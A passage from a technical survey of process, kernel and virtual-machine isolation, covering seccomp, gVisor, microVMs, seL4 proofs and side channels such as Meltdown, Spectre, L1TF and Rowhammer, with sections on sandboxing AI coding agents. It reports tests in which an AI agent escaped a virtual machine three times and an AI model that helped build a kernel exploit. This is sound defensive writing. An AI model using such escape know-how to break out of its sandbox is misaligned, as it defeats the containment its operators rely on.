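Mainstream software still relies mostly on older mechanisms. Lefeuvre and colleagues examined 61 widely used compartmentalized systems and found that most depended on manual separation and heavyweight mechanisms. Intel has sold processors with protection keys since its Skylake generation, but developers who use them to contain hostile code still have to control every WRPKRU instruction.

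Memory tagging has spread further as a defence against bugs. Apple introduced *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which builds on Arm's tagging, with the A19 iPhone chip in September 2025 and later included it in the M5 Mac chip. It protects both the kernel and applications. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* puts the memory overhead at 3%, which matches the space needed for a 4-bit tag on every 16 bytes.

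The tags mainly make it harder for P to exploit a memory bug in the kernel; they do not confine P itself. Clubic's *Claude Mythos aide une équipe à casser la protection phare des Mac* (2026) describes the first public kernel exploit to get past this protection on an M5 Mac. Researchers at the security company Calif found the bugs on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May. It started from an ordinary user account, used only normal system calls, and gained full administrator rights. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model helped to find the bugs and develop the exploit, but people designed the method for getting past the tags.

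Lautier's *Des chercheurs contournent la protection "inviolable" des Mac M5* reports that Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.5. Researchers later bypassed the protection on iPhones too, and iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Apple responded with another update. Tagging therefore makes kernel bugs harder to exploit, but developers still have to fix them.

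Intel and AMD are preparing a memory tagging feature for x86 called ChkTag. Evangelista's *ChkTag* explains that the two companies are writing a single specification so that the same instructions will work on both makers' processors. AMD says the feature should detect buffer overflows and the use of freed memory. Phoronix's *Intel Adapting Linux's LAM In Preparing For ChkTag* reports that Intel began adapting Linux in 2026 for future processors with the feature. ChkTag's stated aim, like that of Arm's tagging, is to catch programming errors, so it should not be treated as a sandbox.

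CHERI is the furthest from general use. Morello remains a research platform, and Wang and colleagues tested their 2026 design on an emulator and a processor built from reprogrammable logic. CheriBSD, which adapts the FreeBSD operating system to CHERI, has included revocation since release 23.11, but its *Userlevel heap temporal memory safety (experimental)* still labels it experimental.

Much of the current work uses RISC-V, including a standard CHERI extension and CHERIoT, a smaller design for microcontrollers. Chisnall's *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* presents CHERIoT as evidence that capabilities can work on very small chips. CHERIoT simplifies revocation by checking each capability a program loads against the table of freed memory. Chisnall has also argued that the RISC-V standard should leave room for new features, because nobody can predict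 what people will build on CHERI in 10 or 20 years.

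## Kernels and hypervisors: the software that holds the privileges

Processor modes, page tables, timers and IOMMUs defend against attempts (a) to (d). Attempt (e) can succeed even when the hardware works perfectly, because P breaks none of the rules that the hardware enforces. P asks the kernel to do something that P may not do itself, and the kernel, which has the necessary privileges, does it.

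### The kernel as a confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this the *confused deputy* problem in 1988. Every system call exposes the kernel to it, because the kernel can access all of memory and the calling program cannot.

When P passes a kernel address to the system call that writes a buffer to a file, only the kernel's own check can stop the copy. The page tables and SMAP let the kernel read its own memory, and the file's permissions allow the write because the file belongs to P. On x86-64 Linux, a program's own addresses normally lie below 2⁴⁷, and the kernel's lie in the upper half of the address space, so the kernel should return an error for any buffer that is not entirely below 2⁴⁷.

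The check is short but must be exact. Suppose the kernel tests only whether the buffer ends below 2⁴⁷, and P supplies the address 0xFFFFFFFFFFFFF000 with a length of 0x2000. The sum doesn't fit in 64 bits, so it wraps around to 0x1000 and passes the test. The kernel must therefore test the starting address first, then whether the length fits in the remaining space. It must do this in every system call that takes an address, including those that device drivers provide, and then use the same values it tested.

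P can also exploit a kernel error unrelated to authority. If a request makes the kernel write past the end of one of its own buffers, P may be able to use the damage to take control of the kernel. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) explains that the location of the error hardly matters in a *monolithic* kernel such as Linux, because the scheduler, file systems and device drivers all share one protection domain. Its example is a buffer overflow in Linux's driver for Marvell Wi-Fi chips, which could let an attacker run arbitrary code with the kernel's privileges.

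Lim and colleagues counted about 24 million lines of code in Linux 6.4, 98% of them in C, a language that does not prevent such overflows. Any one machine uses only part of this code, but that part is still large. Lim and colleagues also cite more than 1,000 vulnerabilities found in the kernel over five years. In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was fixing flaws that let ordinary programs gain full privileges on seven series of the kernel, from 4.14, released in 2017, to 6.18 (AWS, 2026).

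Deputies exist above the kernel too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes AI agents that manage server clusters and carry out a user's request with their own broad permissions instead of the user's. It proposes a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that a tool allows only what both are permitted to do.

### Containers, seccomp and Landlock

Linux has more than 300 system calls, and an ordinary process can try all of them. A container gets its private view from *namespaces*, which are separate lists of the files, processes and network connections that its system calls can refer to. But those calls still run in the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape the container.

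*Seccomp* limits the system calls that a program can make. A process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel then runs at the start of every system call. The filter receives the call's number and the values in its argument registers. It can let the call proceed, return an error or end the process. The process cannot remove the filter, and any processes it starts inherit it. P needs only a few calls, such as those that read its input, write its output and exit. If the filter refuses the rest, P cannot reach flaws in the kernel code that implements them. The container system Docker blocks about 44 calls by default, which leaves most system calls available.

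A seccomp filter cannot read the memory at an address passed to a system call. The call that opens a file passes the address of the file's name, and even if the filter could read the name, another thread of P could replace it before the kernel used it. Seccomp can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot permit one file and refuse another. *Landlock*, which Linux added in version 5.13, can permit some files and refuse others. A process lists the directories and network ports that it still needs and gives up its access to others. The kernel applies the rule after it has found the actual file, so changing the name in memory does not bypass the rule.

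Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine the two for AI coding agents, which run commands that nobody has reviewed. Fixed rules go into Landlock and seccomp. Some decisions depend on details that appear only at run time, such as which server P wants to contact, and for these Sandlock uses a supervisor process:

1. P makes the system call that opens a connection. The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor.
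2. The supervisor copies the destination from P's memory once and compares its copy with a list of permitted destinations.
3. If the destination is on the list, the supervisor takes a duplicate of P's network socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the destination.
4. The kernel gives P the result. P's original call never runs, so the kernel never reads the destination from P's memory again.

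This prevents P from changing the destination after the check. It also makes the supervisor another deputy, since it acts for P with the rights of the developer who started it. A mistake in its checks would recreate attempt (e) in the supervisor, but with less damage than in the kernel because Sandlock runs without administrator rights.

Wang and Zheng found that sending messages through the supervisor raised a typical round trip between two local programs from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra delay matters little to an agent that waits a second or more for a language model to answer. Operations that the kernel can check alone add almost no delay. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed.

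Sandlock still depends on the whole shared kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a virtual machine for hostile programs from different customers.

### A kernel in user mode

Google's *gVisor* puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between P and the host kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary user-mode process and has its own code for files, processes and networking. gVisor redirects P's system calls to the Sentry. The Sentry also makes some calls to the host kernel, but a seccomp filter limits it to the ones it needs.

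P now has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry first, which gives it control only of a confined process. It then has to exploit a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most buffer overflows, so the first step is harder than it would be against a kernel written in C.

The extra kernel makes system calls slower. P's arithmetic still runs directly on the processor, so a program that mostly decompresses images slows down only a little, but one that opens thousands of small files slows down much more. The Sentry also has to imitate Linux closely, and a program that relies on an obscure Linux feature may fail.

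### Root and non-root operation

A virtual machine gives P's side of the boundary its own complete kernel. With Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, the hypervisor runs in *root operation* and guests run in *non-root operation*. Both modes have all four rings, so a guest's kernel runs in ring 0 and P runs in ring 3, as they would on a real machine. When P makes a system call, the processor switches to the guest's kernel without involving the hypervisor.

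This arrangement solves the problem with the Pentium's 17 instructions, which violated the condition in Popek and Goldberg's theorem. If a guest's kernel uses POPF to turn off interrupts, the processor changes the guest's interrupt flag, so the instruction works as intended. But the hypervisor has configured the processor to leave the guest whenever a real interrupt arrives, regardless of that flag, so the guest can't block the hypervisor's timer interrupts.

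A switch from the guest to the hypervisor is called a *VM exit*. Suppose P asks the guest's kernel to read a file from a virtual disk:

1. The guest's kernel writes a request into a queue in the guest's memory, giving the disk block and the address of a buffer. It then writes to a register of the virtual disk to announce the request.
2. The register does not exist in hardware, so the write causes an exit. The processor saves the guest's program counter, stack pointer and control registers, loads the hypervisor's, and records the reason for the exit.
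3. The hypervisor passes the request to a *device emulator*, an ordinary process on the host that imitates the disk.
4. The emulator checks that the block belongs to this guest's disk and that the buffer lies in this guest's memory. It then reads the data with a system call to the host's kernel.
5. The hypervisor resumes the guest.

In the fourth step, as in the system call that writes a buffer, a more privileged party has to verify an address supplied by a less privileged one before using it. Attempt (e) therefore remains possible, but P has fewer places to try it, because the host has to handle several dozen kinds of exit and a few virtual devices instead of hundreds of system calls.

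### Twenty-four reads for one address

The guest's kernel keeps page tables for P, but the frame numbers in them are *guest-physical*, meaning they refer to the memory that the guest appears to have. The hypervisor keeps a second set, the *nested page tables*, that maps each guest-physical frame to a frame in the host, and the processor uses both sets to translate P's addresses.

Suppose P has taken over its guest's kernel and can write anything to the guest's page tables. The payroll data is in host frame 0x2A7, so P enters that frame number in a page table. The processor treats the number as a guest frame and looks it up in the nested tables, which give the host frame that the hypervisor assigned to it. If the hypervisor assigned none, the access causes an exit. P can therefore rearrange the guest's own memory but cannot access anything outside it.

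Every frame number in the guest's tables needs this extra translation, including the ones that tell the processor where the next guest table is. With four levels in each tree, the worst case is:

| Step | Reads of nested tables | Reads of guest tables | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the guest's first-level table and read its entry | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Locate the second-level table and read its entry | 4 | 1 | 10 |
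| Locate the third-level table and read its entry | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Locate the fourth-level table and read its entry | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Translate the address of the data | 4 | 0 | 24 |

The first row needs a nested walk because the guest's CR3 register also holds a guest-physical address. With *g* guest levels and *h* nested levels, the processor makes *g*(*h* + 1) + *h* reads. That is 24 reads for four levels in each tree, compared with 4 on a machine without virtualisation, and 35 for five levels in each. Reading the data itself always takes one more access.

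The worst case occurs only if the processor has stored none of the intermediate results. Normally, the TLB holds the translation from P's page to the host's frame, so the access needs no walk. The hypervisor can also map the guest's memory with 2 MB pages, which removes one nested level and reduces the maximum to 4 × 4 + 3 = 19.

Before processors had nested page tables, hypervisors kept a combined table for each guest process and updated it whenever the guest changed its own, which required frequent exits to the hypervisor. Nested tables let the guest edit its page tables without these exits, but they make page-table walks longer.

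### Protecting a guest from its host

The nested tables restrict the guest but not the hypervisor, which can normally read all of a guest's memory. A *confidential virtual machine* protects a guest from its host. A hospital might use one to process records on a cloud provider's computers without trusting the provider's staff or software.

In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also keeps a table recording which guest owns each host frame and at which guest-physical address. This stops the hypervisor from writing to the guest's private frames or secretly swapping two of them. The processor can also sign a record of the guest's initial contents. The hospital checks this signature before it sends any patient data, a procedure called *attestation*.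 Intel's equivalent is TDX. *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Intel will discontinue its older SGX enclaves.

Confidential virtual machines remove the host's kernel and hypervisor from the trusted computing base for the guest's secrets. The processor, its security firmware and the guest's own kernel must still be trusted. The host can still refuse to run the guest, so availability is not guaranteed.

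None of this helps to contain P. If P runs in a confidential virtual machine, the host can still limit P's memory, devices and processor time, but cannot inspect that memory for signs of an attack. A provider that wants to watch an untrusted program closely therefore has a reason not to offer it this protection.

### Firecracker and Kata Containers

A *microVM* is a virtual machine with a reduced kernel and very few virtual devices. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes Firecracker, the company's device emulator for microVMs, as technology for securely running containers and short functions from many customers. The general-purpose emulator QEMU emulates decades of PC hardware and has more than a million lines of code, while Firecracker had about 50,000 in 2020, according to its developers. *Kata Containers* applies the same idea to containers by running each pod, a group of containers that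 work together, in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

A smaller emulator can still have serious flaws. The AWS bulletin from April 2026 describes a memory error in Firecracker that let a guest's administrator crash the emulator and might have let them run code on the host. To limit the damage from such flaws, Firecracker comes with a *jailer*, which removes the emulator's privileges and puts it behind a seccomp filter. An attacker who takes over the emulator is still confined and has to defeat the host's kernel.

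On a typical Linux host, the kernel contains the hypervisor and carries a microVM's data to the disk and the network. P, running inside the microVM, cannot make system calls to the host's kernel directly, but some of that kernel's code still processes data that P controls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) argues for microVMs on the ground that an untrusted agent cannot reach the host's kernel, which is too strong a claim for such a host.

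The following table compares the boundaries. The start-up times are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng.

| Boundary | What handles P's system calls | What P can attack on the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Host's kernel | Every system call | 1 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | Host's kernel | Most system calls | 300 ms |
| Seccomp and Landlock (Sandlock) | Host's kernel, with a supervisor for some calls | The permitted calls and the supervisor | 6 ms |
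| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the calls it may make | 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Guest's kernel | The hypervisor, the emulator, and the host code that serves them | 100 ms |

Stronger isolation does not always mean a slower start. In this table, Firecracker takes about a third as long as the container, even though it has to start a kernel. The comparison is rough because Wang and Zheng timed only Sandlock, an unconfined process and a standard Docker installation. In their test, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a command that prints one line.

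Start-up time matters most for programs that run briefly and often. A coding agent may issue dozens of commands a minute. Starting a new sandbox for each of 30 commands would add about 9 seconds in total with the container and 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. A service can avoid the delay by preparing sandboxes in advance. It can also reuse one sandbox for many commands, but then anything P leaves behind can affect the next task. Podala Narasimha recommends discarding the sandbox after each session.

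### Few people run their agents in a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of these 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never tried. Most of those 35 said they had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

Prasakis calls the survey informal and does not generalise from it. The respondents came from the author's professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security. Security professionals probably know more about sandboxes than most developers, so the share among all users could well be lower.

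The 33 current and former sandbox users complained mainly about practical matters. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked setting up their tools again inside the sandbox, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, is meant to remove these obstacles. It copies the agent's settings into the guest and automatically shares the user's current directory with it. It also keeps the agent's login credentials outside the guest, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests. In a comparison of five sandboxes, SideKernel and Docker's microVM product each passed 19 of 23 tests of such features, and the other three passed 12. Because Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, the comparison is better evidence of which features each sandbox has than of which sandbox is best.

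Each convenience gives the agent some access. As Prasakis acknowledges, an agent in SideKernel can read, change or delete everything in the shared directory. This is not a failure of the virtual machine, because the user granted the access. If the directory holds the only copy of a project, the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but not the project.

### Escapes in 2026 and the case for a smaller interface

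Virtual machines have nevertheless become less dependable against skilled attackers. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes tests for the security company Trail of Bits in which an AI agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, twice through flaws that developers had already disclosed or fixed. Dinaburg concluded that nobody should assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. A flaw in the host's Linux kernel that became public in October 2026 let a guest take over its host, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, though AWS said in a bulletin that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda or Fargate services. The Hacker News reported another guest-to-host flaw in November in *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

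Operators can respond by exposing much less than they usually do. P decompresses images, so its virtual machine needs no network card, screen or shared clipboard. If the operator removes them, P can't reach flaws in the code that serves them. Building the emulator with only the necessary devices leaves fewer errors for an attacker to exploit, and confining it with its own seccomp filter limits what the attacker gains from each one.

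Faster patching also helps, and would have blocked the two of Dinaburg's escapes that used known flaws. But a source code fix protects a machine only after a distributor has packaged it and the operator has installed it, which for a kernel usually means restarting the computer. Developers also fix some errors without recognising that they affect security, so distributors may not treat those fixes as urgent. Even within one company, timing can vary: AWS scheduled its updates for the May 2026 kernel flaws for 19 May on some of its container products, 25 May on Fargate and 26 May on its data-processing service.

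Both measures reduce the exposure, and together they can make an escape much harder. They do less against an attacker who can find new flaws in the remaining code, as the agent did in the third escape. Against such an attacker, an operator who doesn't give P a separate computer has to rely on that code having no flaws.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Researchers have mathematically proved much of this for one small kernel, *seL4*. It is a *microkernel*, which keeps only basic functions such as scheduling, memory management and messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run as separate programs in user mode. Programs refer to memory and services through capabilities, which the kernel stores where programs cannot alter them.

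A team in Australia completed the first main proof in 2009, with a computer program checking every step. Later work added two more results:

- *Functional correctness*: everything the kernel's C code can do is something that its specification allows. The specification states the effect of each system call, including calls with invalid arguments. It follows that the kernel never overruns a buffer and never omits a check that the specification requires.
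- *Integrity*: a program can change only the data that its capabilities allow it to change, whichever system calls it makes.
- *Confidentiality*: a program cannot learn data that its capabilities do not allow it to read, either directly or through the kernel's behaviour.

A functionally correct kernel could still leak the payroll data if its specification permitted the leak. The integrity and confidentiality proofs rule this out in the specification, and the functional correctness proof extends their results to the code. On some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the compiled machine instructions, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

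These results answer attempt (e) as far as the kernel is concerned, provided that whoever sets up the system distributes the capabilities correctly. If P receives a capability for the payroll program's memory by mistake, seL4 will correctly let P use it. The proofs also do not cover user-mode programs, so a file server that works for both P and the payroll program can still become a confused deputy. Capabilities reduce this risk if P must hand over a capability for the file it wants, because the server can then use P's authority instead of its own.

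### Why Linux has no such proof

Lim and colleagues report that verifying seL4 took 11 person-years for about 9,000 lines of code. At the same rate, the 24 million lines of Linux 6.4 would take about 29,000 person-years, and the true figure could be higher because Linux's parts are more interdependent. The estimate assumes that people write the proofs as they did for seL4, and better automation could reduce it greatly.

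Even if proofs took little effort, someone would first have to state precisely what Linux should do, and no complete specification exists. Developers also make more than 75,000 changes to the kernel a year, about 200 a day, and each could invalidate part of a proof.

Replacing Linux with a microkernel would avoid much of this work, but drivers and applications would need adapting, and requests that a monolithic kernel handles internally would have to cross between protection domains. Lim and colleagues identify these crossings as a particular burden for fast devices such as network cards. Microkernels have therefore done best in specialised roles. For example, a relative of seL4 runs on the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's devices.

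Lim and colleagues favour dividing existing kernels into compartments. Some of the systems they review confine a risky component, such as a Wi-Fi driver, so that an error there cannot alter the rest of the kernel. Others treat the whole kernel as unreliable and protect a small, critical part from it. Both approaches limit the damage from an error but do not show that the code is free of errors.

The seL4 proofs apply to a mathematical model of the processor and assume that the real one matches it. The original proofs also assume that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, and that the kernel clears outdated entries from the TLB and caches. Devices must not be able to overwrite the kernel through direct memory access, so the system needs either an IOMMU or trusted drivers. The model also leaves out time, so the confidentiality theorem does not rule out P deducing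 a secret from how long an operation takes.

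## Leaks and errors below the instruction set: speculation, caches and memory cells

The seL4 proofs and the page-table argument both concern a processor's *architecture*, the behaviour its manual specifies for software. The *microarchitecture* is how a particular chip implements that behaviour, using caches, predictors and buffers whose design the manual mostly leaves open. The manual specifies which value a load returns but not how long the load takes. Data from the nearest cache arrives within about five clock cycles, while data from main memory can take several hundred. P can therefore time its own loads to learn which data the chip used recently. A path that leaks information through such effects is called a *side channel*, or a *covert channel* if a program deliberately uses it to send data.

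### Meltdown: a permission check that came too late

Until 2018, P's page tables usually mapped the whole kernel, and only the user/supervisor bit kept P from reading it. Xiao and colleagues divide the handling of a forbidden load into two phases. In the first, the processor detects the violation while the load is in progress. If the data has not arrived, the processor cancels the fetch and supplies a dummy value such as zero, but if it has, later instructions may already be using it. In the second phase, when the load becomes the oldest instruction in the reorder buffer, the processor discards the load and everything after it, and raises the page fault.

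P's registers end up exactly as the manual specifies. But the discarded instructions may have loaded data into the cache, and which data they loaded can depend on the forbidden value. The processor does not undo this change to the cache, so P can infer the value by timing later memory accesses. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) traces the flaw to chips that do not enforce the user/supervisor bit on *transient* instructions, which execute but never officially complete.

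In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read kernel memory this way on Intel processors at up to 503 KB per second, with errors in 0.02% of bytes. A gigabyte would take about 35 minutes. Linux maps all physical memory into the kernel's part of the address space, so P could read the payroll program's data too, even from inside a container. The attack failed on the AMD and Arm chips the researchers tried, but they could not rule out that a faster version would work. Arm later listed one of its designs, the Cortex-A75, as affected.

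According to the manual, all four premises of the page-table argument held on these machines. The argument also relied on an unstated assumption that a refused access leaves no trace, which Meltdown showed to be false.

### Separate page tables for the kernel

Operating systems responded with *kernel page-table isolation*, which gives each process two sets of page tables. While P runs, the processor uses a set that maps P's pages and only the small part of the kernel needed to handle a trap. A load from any other kernel address finds no entry, so the processor has no frame number and cannot fetch the data, however late it checks permissions. When P makes a system call, the kernel's entry routine points CR3 to the full tables, and the kernel switches back before returning. The kernel pages that remain mapped hold no passwords, but Lipp and colleagues warned that they may contain addresses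 that reveal where the rest of the kernel is.

*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) attributes the slowdown to an extra switch of page tables on entry to every system call, another on exit, and slower copying of data from the program to the kernel. The designers of the technique, who had intended it to hide the kernel's location, measured an average slowdown of 0.28%. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, expected between 0.1% and 6% on that company's servers, depending on how often they made system calls. A program that mostly decompresses images would slow down very little.

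Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, tested several generations of processors with LEBench, a set of programs that make heavy use of the Linux kernel. All the repairs for speculative leaks together slowed the older chips by more than 30% and the newest by less than 3%. The newer chips no longer needed the repairs that slowed them most, though the individual repairs had not become much faster.

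Intel announced a hardware fix for Meltdown in 2018, and Linux leaves the separate page tables off on processors that report having it. *Fallout* (2019) questioned whether this was safe. It showed that a user program could recover data the kernel had recently written through another leak, and that some chips with the Meltdown fix were more exposed to this leak than older ones.

Lipp and colleagues had proposed a simpler hardware check. If the kernel always occupies the upper half of the address space, the processor can determine from the address alone that user mode may not access it. Intel introduced a feature of this kind, Linear Address Space Separation, in its Xeon 6 server processors. The Linux kernel's *x86/cpufeatures*, a change merged into a development branch in November 2025, gives another reason for the feature. An ordinary permission check requires a walk through the page tables,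 and the time this takes can reveal how the kernel has arranged its memory, but the new check needs no walk.

### Spectre: the victim's own code on a wrong path

Spectre exploits the way processors predict, from past behaviour, which way a program will branch. Suppose the photo application that uses P as a library accepts an index from P and reads an array only if the index is below 1,000. If P supplies a much larger index and the processor predicts that it is valid, the processor briefly executes the read and fetches whatever lies at that distance from the array, perhaps a password. If the application's next instruction reads from an address that depends on the fetched value, it leaves a trace of that value in the cache.

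No permission check fails here, because the application may read its own memory. The page tables and the application's code are correct, but the assumption that a program only follows the paths its author wrote is false. The same problem affects the kernel's checks on system calls, so P can try a speculative version of attempt (e) against a kernel that has no bugs in the ordinary sense.

In another variant, the attacker influences the *branch target predictor*, which predicts the destination of a computed jump. The victim then speculatively runs a piece of its own code that it would not normally run at that point.

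Meltdown could be repaired by correcting one late check, but Spectre arises from prediction, which processors need for speed. The processor also cannot identify which comparisons in a program protect a secret. Developers therefore add instructions at vulnerable places that force an out-of-range index to a harmless value, even when the processor has predicted the wrong path, or that make the processor wait. For computed jumps, chips offer modes that prevent a user program's predictions from affecting the kernel's jumps, and a barrier instruction that clears earlier predictions. Behrens found that the repairs in the Firefox browser and the system beneath it slowed a JavaScript benchmark by about 20%, and that the slowdown was nearly the same across processor generations.

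### What Spectre means for isolation inside one address space

A language or compiler that confines P with comparisons stops it from overwriting outside memory, since the processor discards speculative stores, but does not reliably stop it from learning secrets held there. Engineers at Google concluded in 2019 that no programming language could keep such secrets on its own within one address space. Chrome had already begun to put different websites in separate processes, which raised its memory use by 10 to 13%. Because confinement within a process does not reliably keep secrets, it also makes sense for the V8 sandbox to protect only the integrity of outside memory.

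Software fault isolation resists speculative leaks somewhat better when it forces each address into P's region instead of comparing it with a limit, because the processor has no comparison result to guess. The forced address stays in the region even on a wrong path, unless a mispredicted jump skips the instruction that forces it. Protection keys have a weakness closer to Meltdown's, since researchers found that transient instructions on some Intel processors could use data that the keys should have blocked.

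A 2026 attack called Branch Target Reuse affects programs that generate machine code as they run, as JavaScript engines do. The processor may keep a record of a jump into generated code after the engine has deleted that code and put something else at the same address. It then speculatively enters the new code at the wrong point. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that researchers used small filter programs to make the Linux kernel leak the root user's password hash on Intel processors. Seccomp, a tool for confining P, relies on this kind of filter and so gives P a way to place code in the kernel.

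Linux now clears the predictions when it reuses such memory. According to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*, Mozilla chose to focus on keeping websites in separate processes. Linuxiac reports that the attack leaks about 8 bytes per second, while TechRadar reports more than 5 KB per second, so one of them has probably confused the units. Even the lower rate would reveal a 100-byte hash in about 13 seconds once the attacker had found it.

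### L1TF: old processors in public clouds

The nested page tables should stop a guest from reading a host frame by writing the frame's number into a guest page table. This protection can fail during speculation on Intel processors with the *L1 Terminal Fault* flaw (L1TF), which researchers discovered in January 2018. If the guest's entry is marked absent, the processor ends the table walk but still looks for the frame in the core's nearest cache, using the guest's number as a host frame number and skipping the nested tables.

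Newer chips do not have the flaw. On older ones, the complete fix is to turn off nested page tables, which cloud providers consider too slow. They instead empty the cache before a guest runs and let only virtual machines that trust each other share a core. These measures are meant to keep sensitive data out of the cache when a guest could read it.

*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was not enough. The hypervisor contained an array access that could speculatively read past the array's limit and bring the data into the cache, where L1TF could reach it. This was only half of a Spectre attack, because nothing afterwards revealed the value, and developers had considered such code harmless. In Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the private key of a web server in another virtual machine, taking 14.2 hours on average. All ten attempts succeeded on a machine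 with heavy artificial load. The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on hosts reserved for them, with the providers' permission.

The same attack on AWS revealed some of the host's data but none from other guests, because AWS's hypervisor does not keep guest memory in its own page tables. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, said that customers' guest data was not at risk and that they did not need to act. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000 and deployed *address space isolation*, in which the hypervisor normally runs with page tables that omit sensitive data. Both defences apply the idea behind kernel page-table isolation to the hypervisor. Linux developers removed the faulty array access, but Google had searched for such code in 2020 and missed this instance, so searches are unlikely to find every instance.

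### VMScape: predictions that cross from guest to host

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, attacks the device emulator that runs as a process on the host. Processors already kept a guest's branch predictions from steering the host's kernel, and Linux protected processes from each other when it switched between them. But the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that the emulator can run straight after a guest stops, without such a switch, so the guest's predictions are still in place. It also notes that a program inside a guest might use the hypervisor as a confused deputy to attack its own guest's kernel.

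VMScape affects several Intel generations and AMD's Zen designs. Linux now issues a barrier to clear branch predictions before the emulator first runs after a guest stops. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing fixes are sufficient and lists alternatives that may be faster on particular processors. According to MiTAC Computing's summary for its server customers, AMD says that Zen 1 to Zen 5 are potentially affected and that it will help Linux and hypervisor developers with software fixes.

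According to Kaspersky, earlier studies of attacks on virtual machines made the impractical assumption that the attacker had already installed malware on the host. VMScape requires only control of a guest, but it is slow. Linux Adictos gives a rate of 32 bytes per second, so copying a gigabyte would take about a year. Copying a 32-byte encryption key would take one second, though most of the attacker's work would go into finding it.

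### Rowhammer and other unauthorised changes

The page-table argument requires that P cannot write to its own tables, but *Rowhammer* can change them anyway. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Rapid, repeated access to one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows before their next refresh and flip some of their bits. If this flips the writable bit in the entry for P's input buffer, P can write to that buffer, even though neither P nor the kernel wrote to the table. Researchers demonstrated the effect in 2014 on 110 of 129 memory modules tested, and in 2015 a team at Google used it to alter page tables and take over a machine.

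Makers of DDR4 memory added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits track only some rows, and in 2020 researchers found access patterns that evaded them. DDR5, the current generation, adds error correction inside each chip and better support for extra refreshes. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google still flipped bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. Their attack, Phoenix, gained full control of an ordinary PC in as little as 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 8.4%.

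A 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard offers a more thorough defence, a counter for every row. When a count gets too high, the memory signals the processor to pause so that it can refresh the neighbouring rows. A software update cannot add these counters to modules already in use.

Graphics memory has the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the GPU that Lin and colleagues later used to take over a host. A single flip in a stored image-recognition model reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Another user of a shared GPU could therefore ruin a model's results without being able to read or write its memory. Error correction would have repaired these single flips, but it makes the GPU up to 10% slower and uses 6.25% of its memory. It protects less well against attacks that flip several bits in the same word.

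Processors can also execute corrupted instructions. AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption*, published in May 2026, describes a flaw in the cache that holds decoded instructions on Zen 2 processors, which might let an attacker corrupt instructions that execute at a higher privilege level. This directly threatens the separation between modes, because a system call is safe only if the processor runs nothing but the kernel's own instructions once it enters ring 0. AMD found the flaw internally and supplied firmware updates for most affected products, but its EPYC 7002 servers need an operating system update. The bulletin gives no figure for the effect on speed.

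### Closing timing channels in seL4

Most of these repairs deal with one known leak at a time. In 2019, Ge and colleagues, including one of seL4's main designers, proposed that a kernel should instead provide *time protection*, meaning that one program's actions should not affect the timing another can observe. They built it into an experimental version of seL4, which divides whatever hardware it can between programs and resets the rest.

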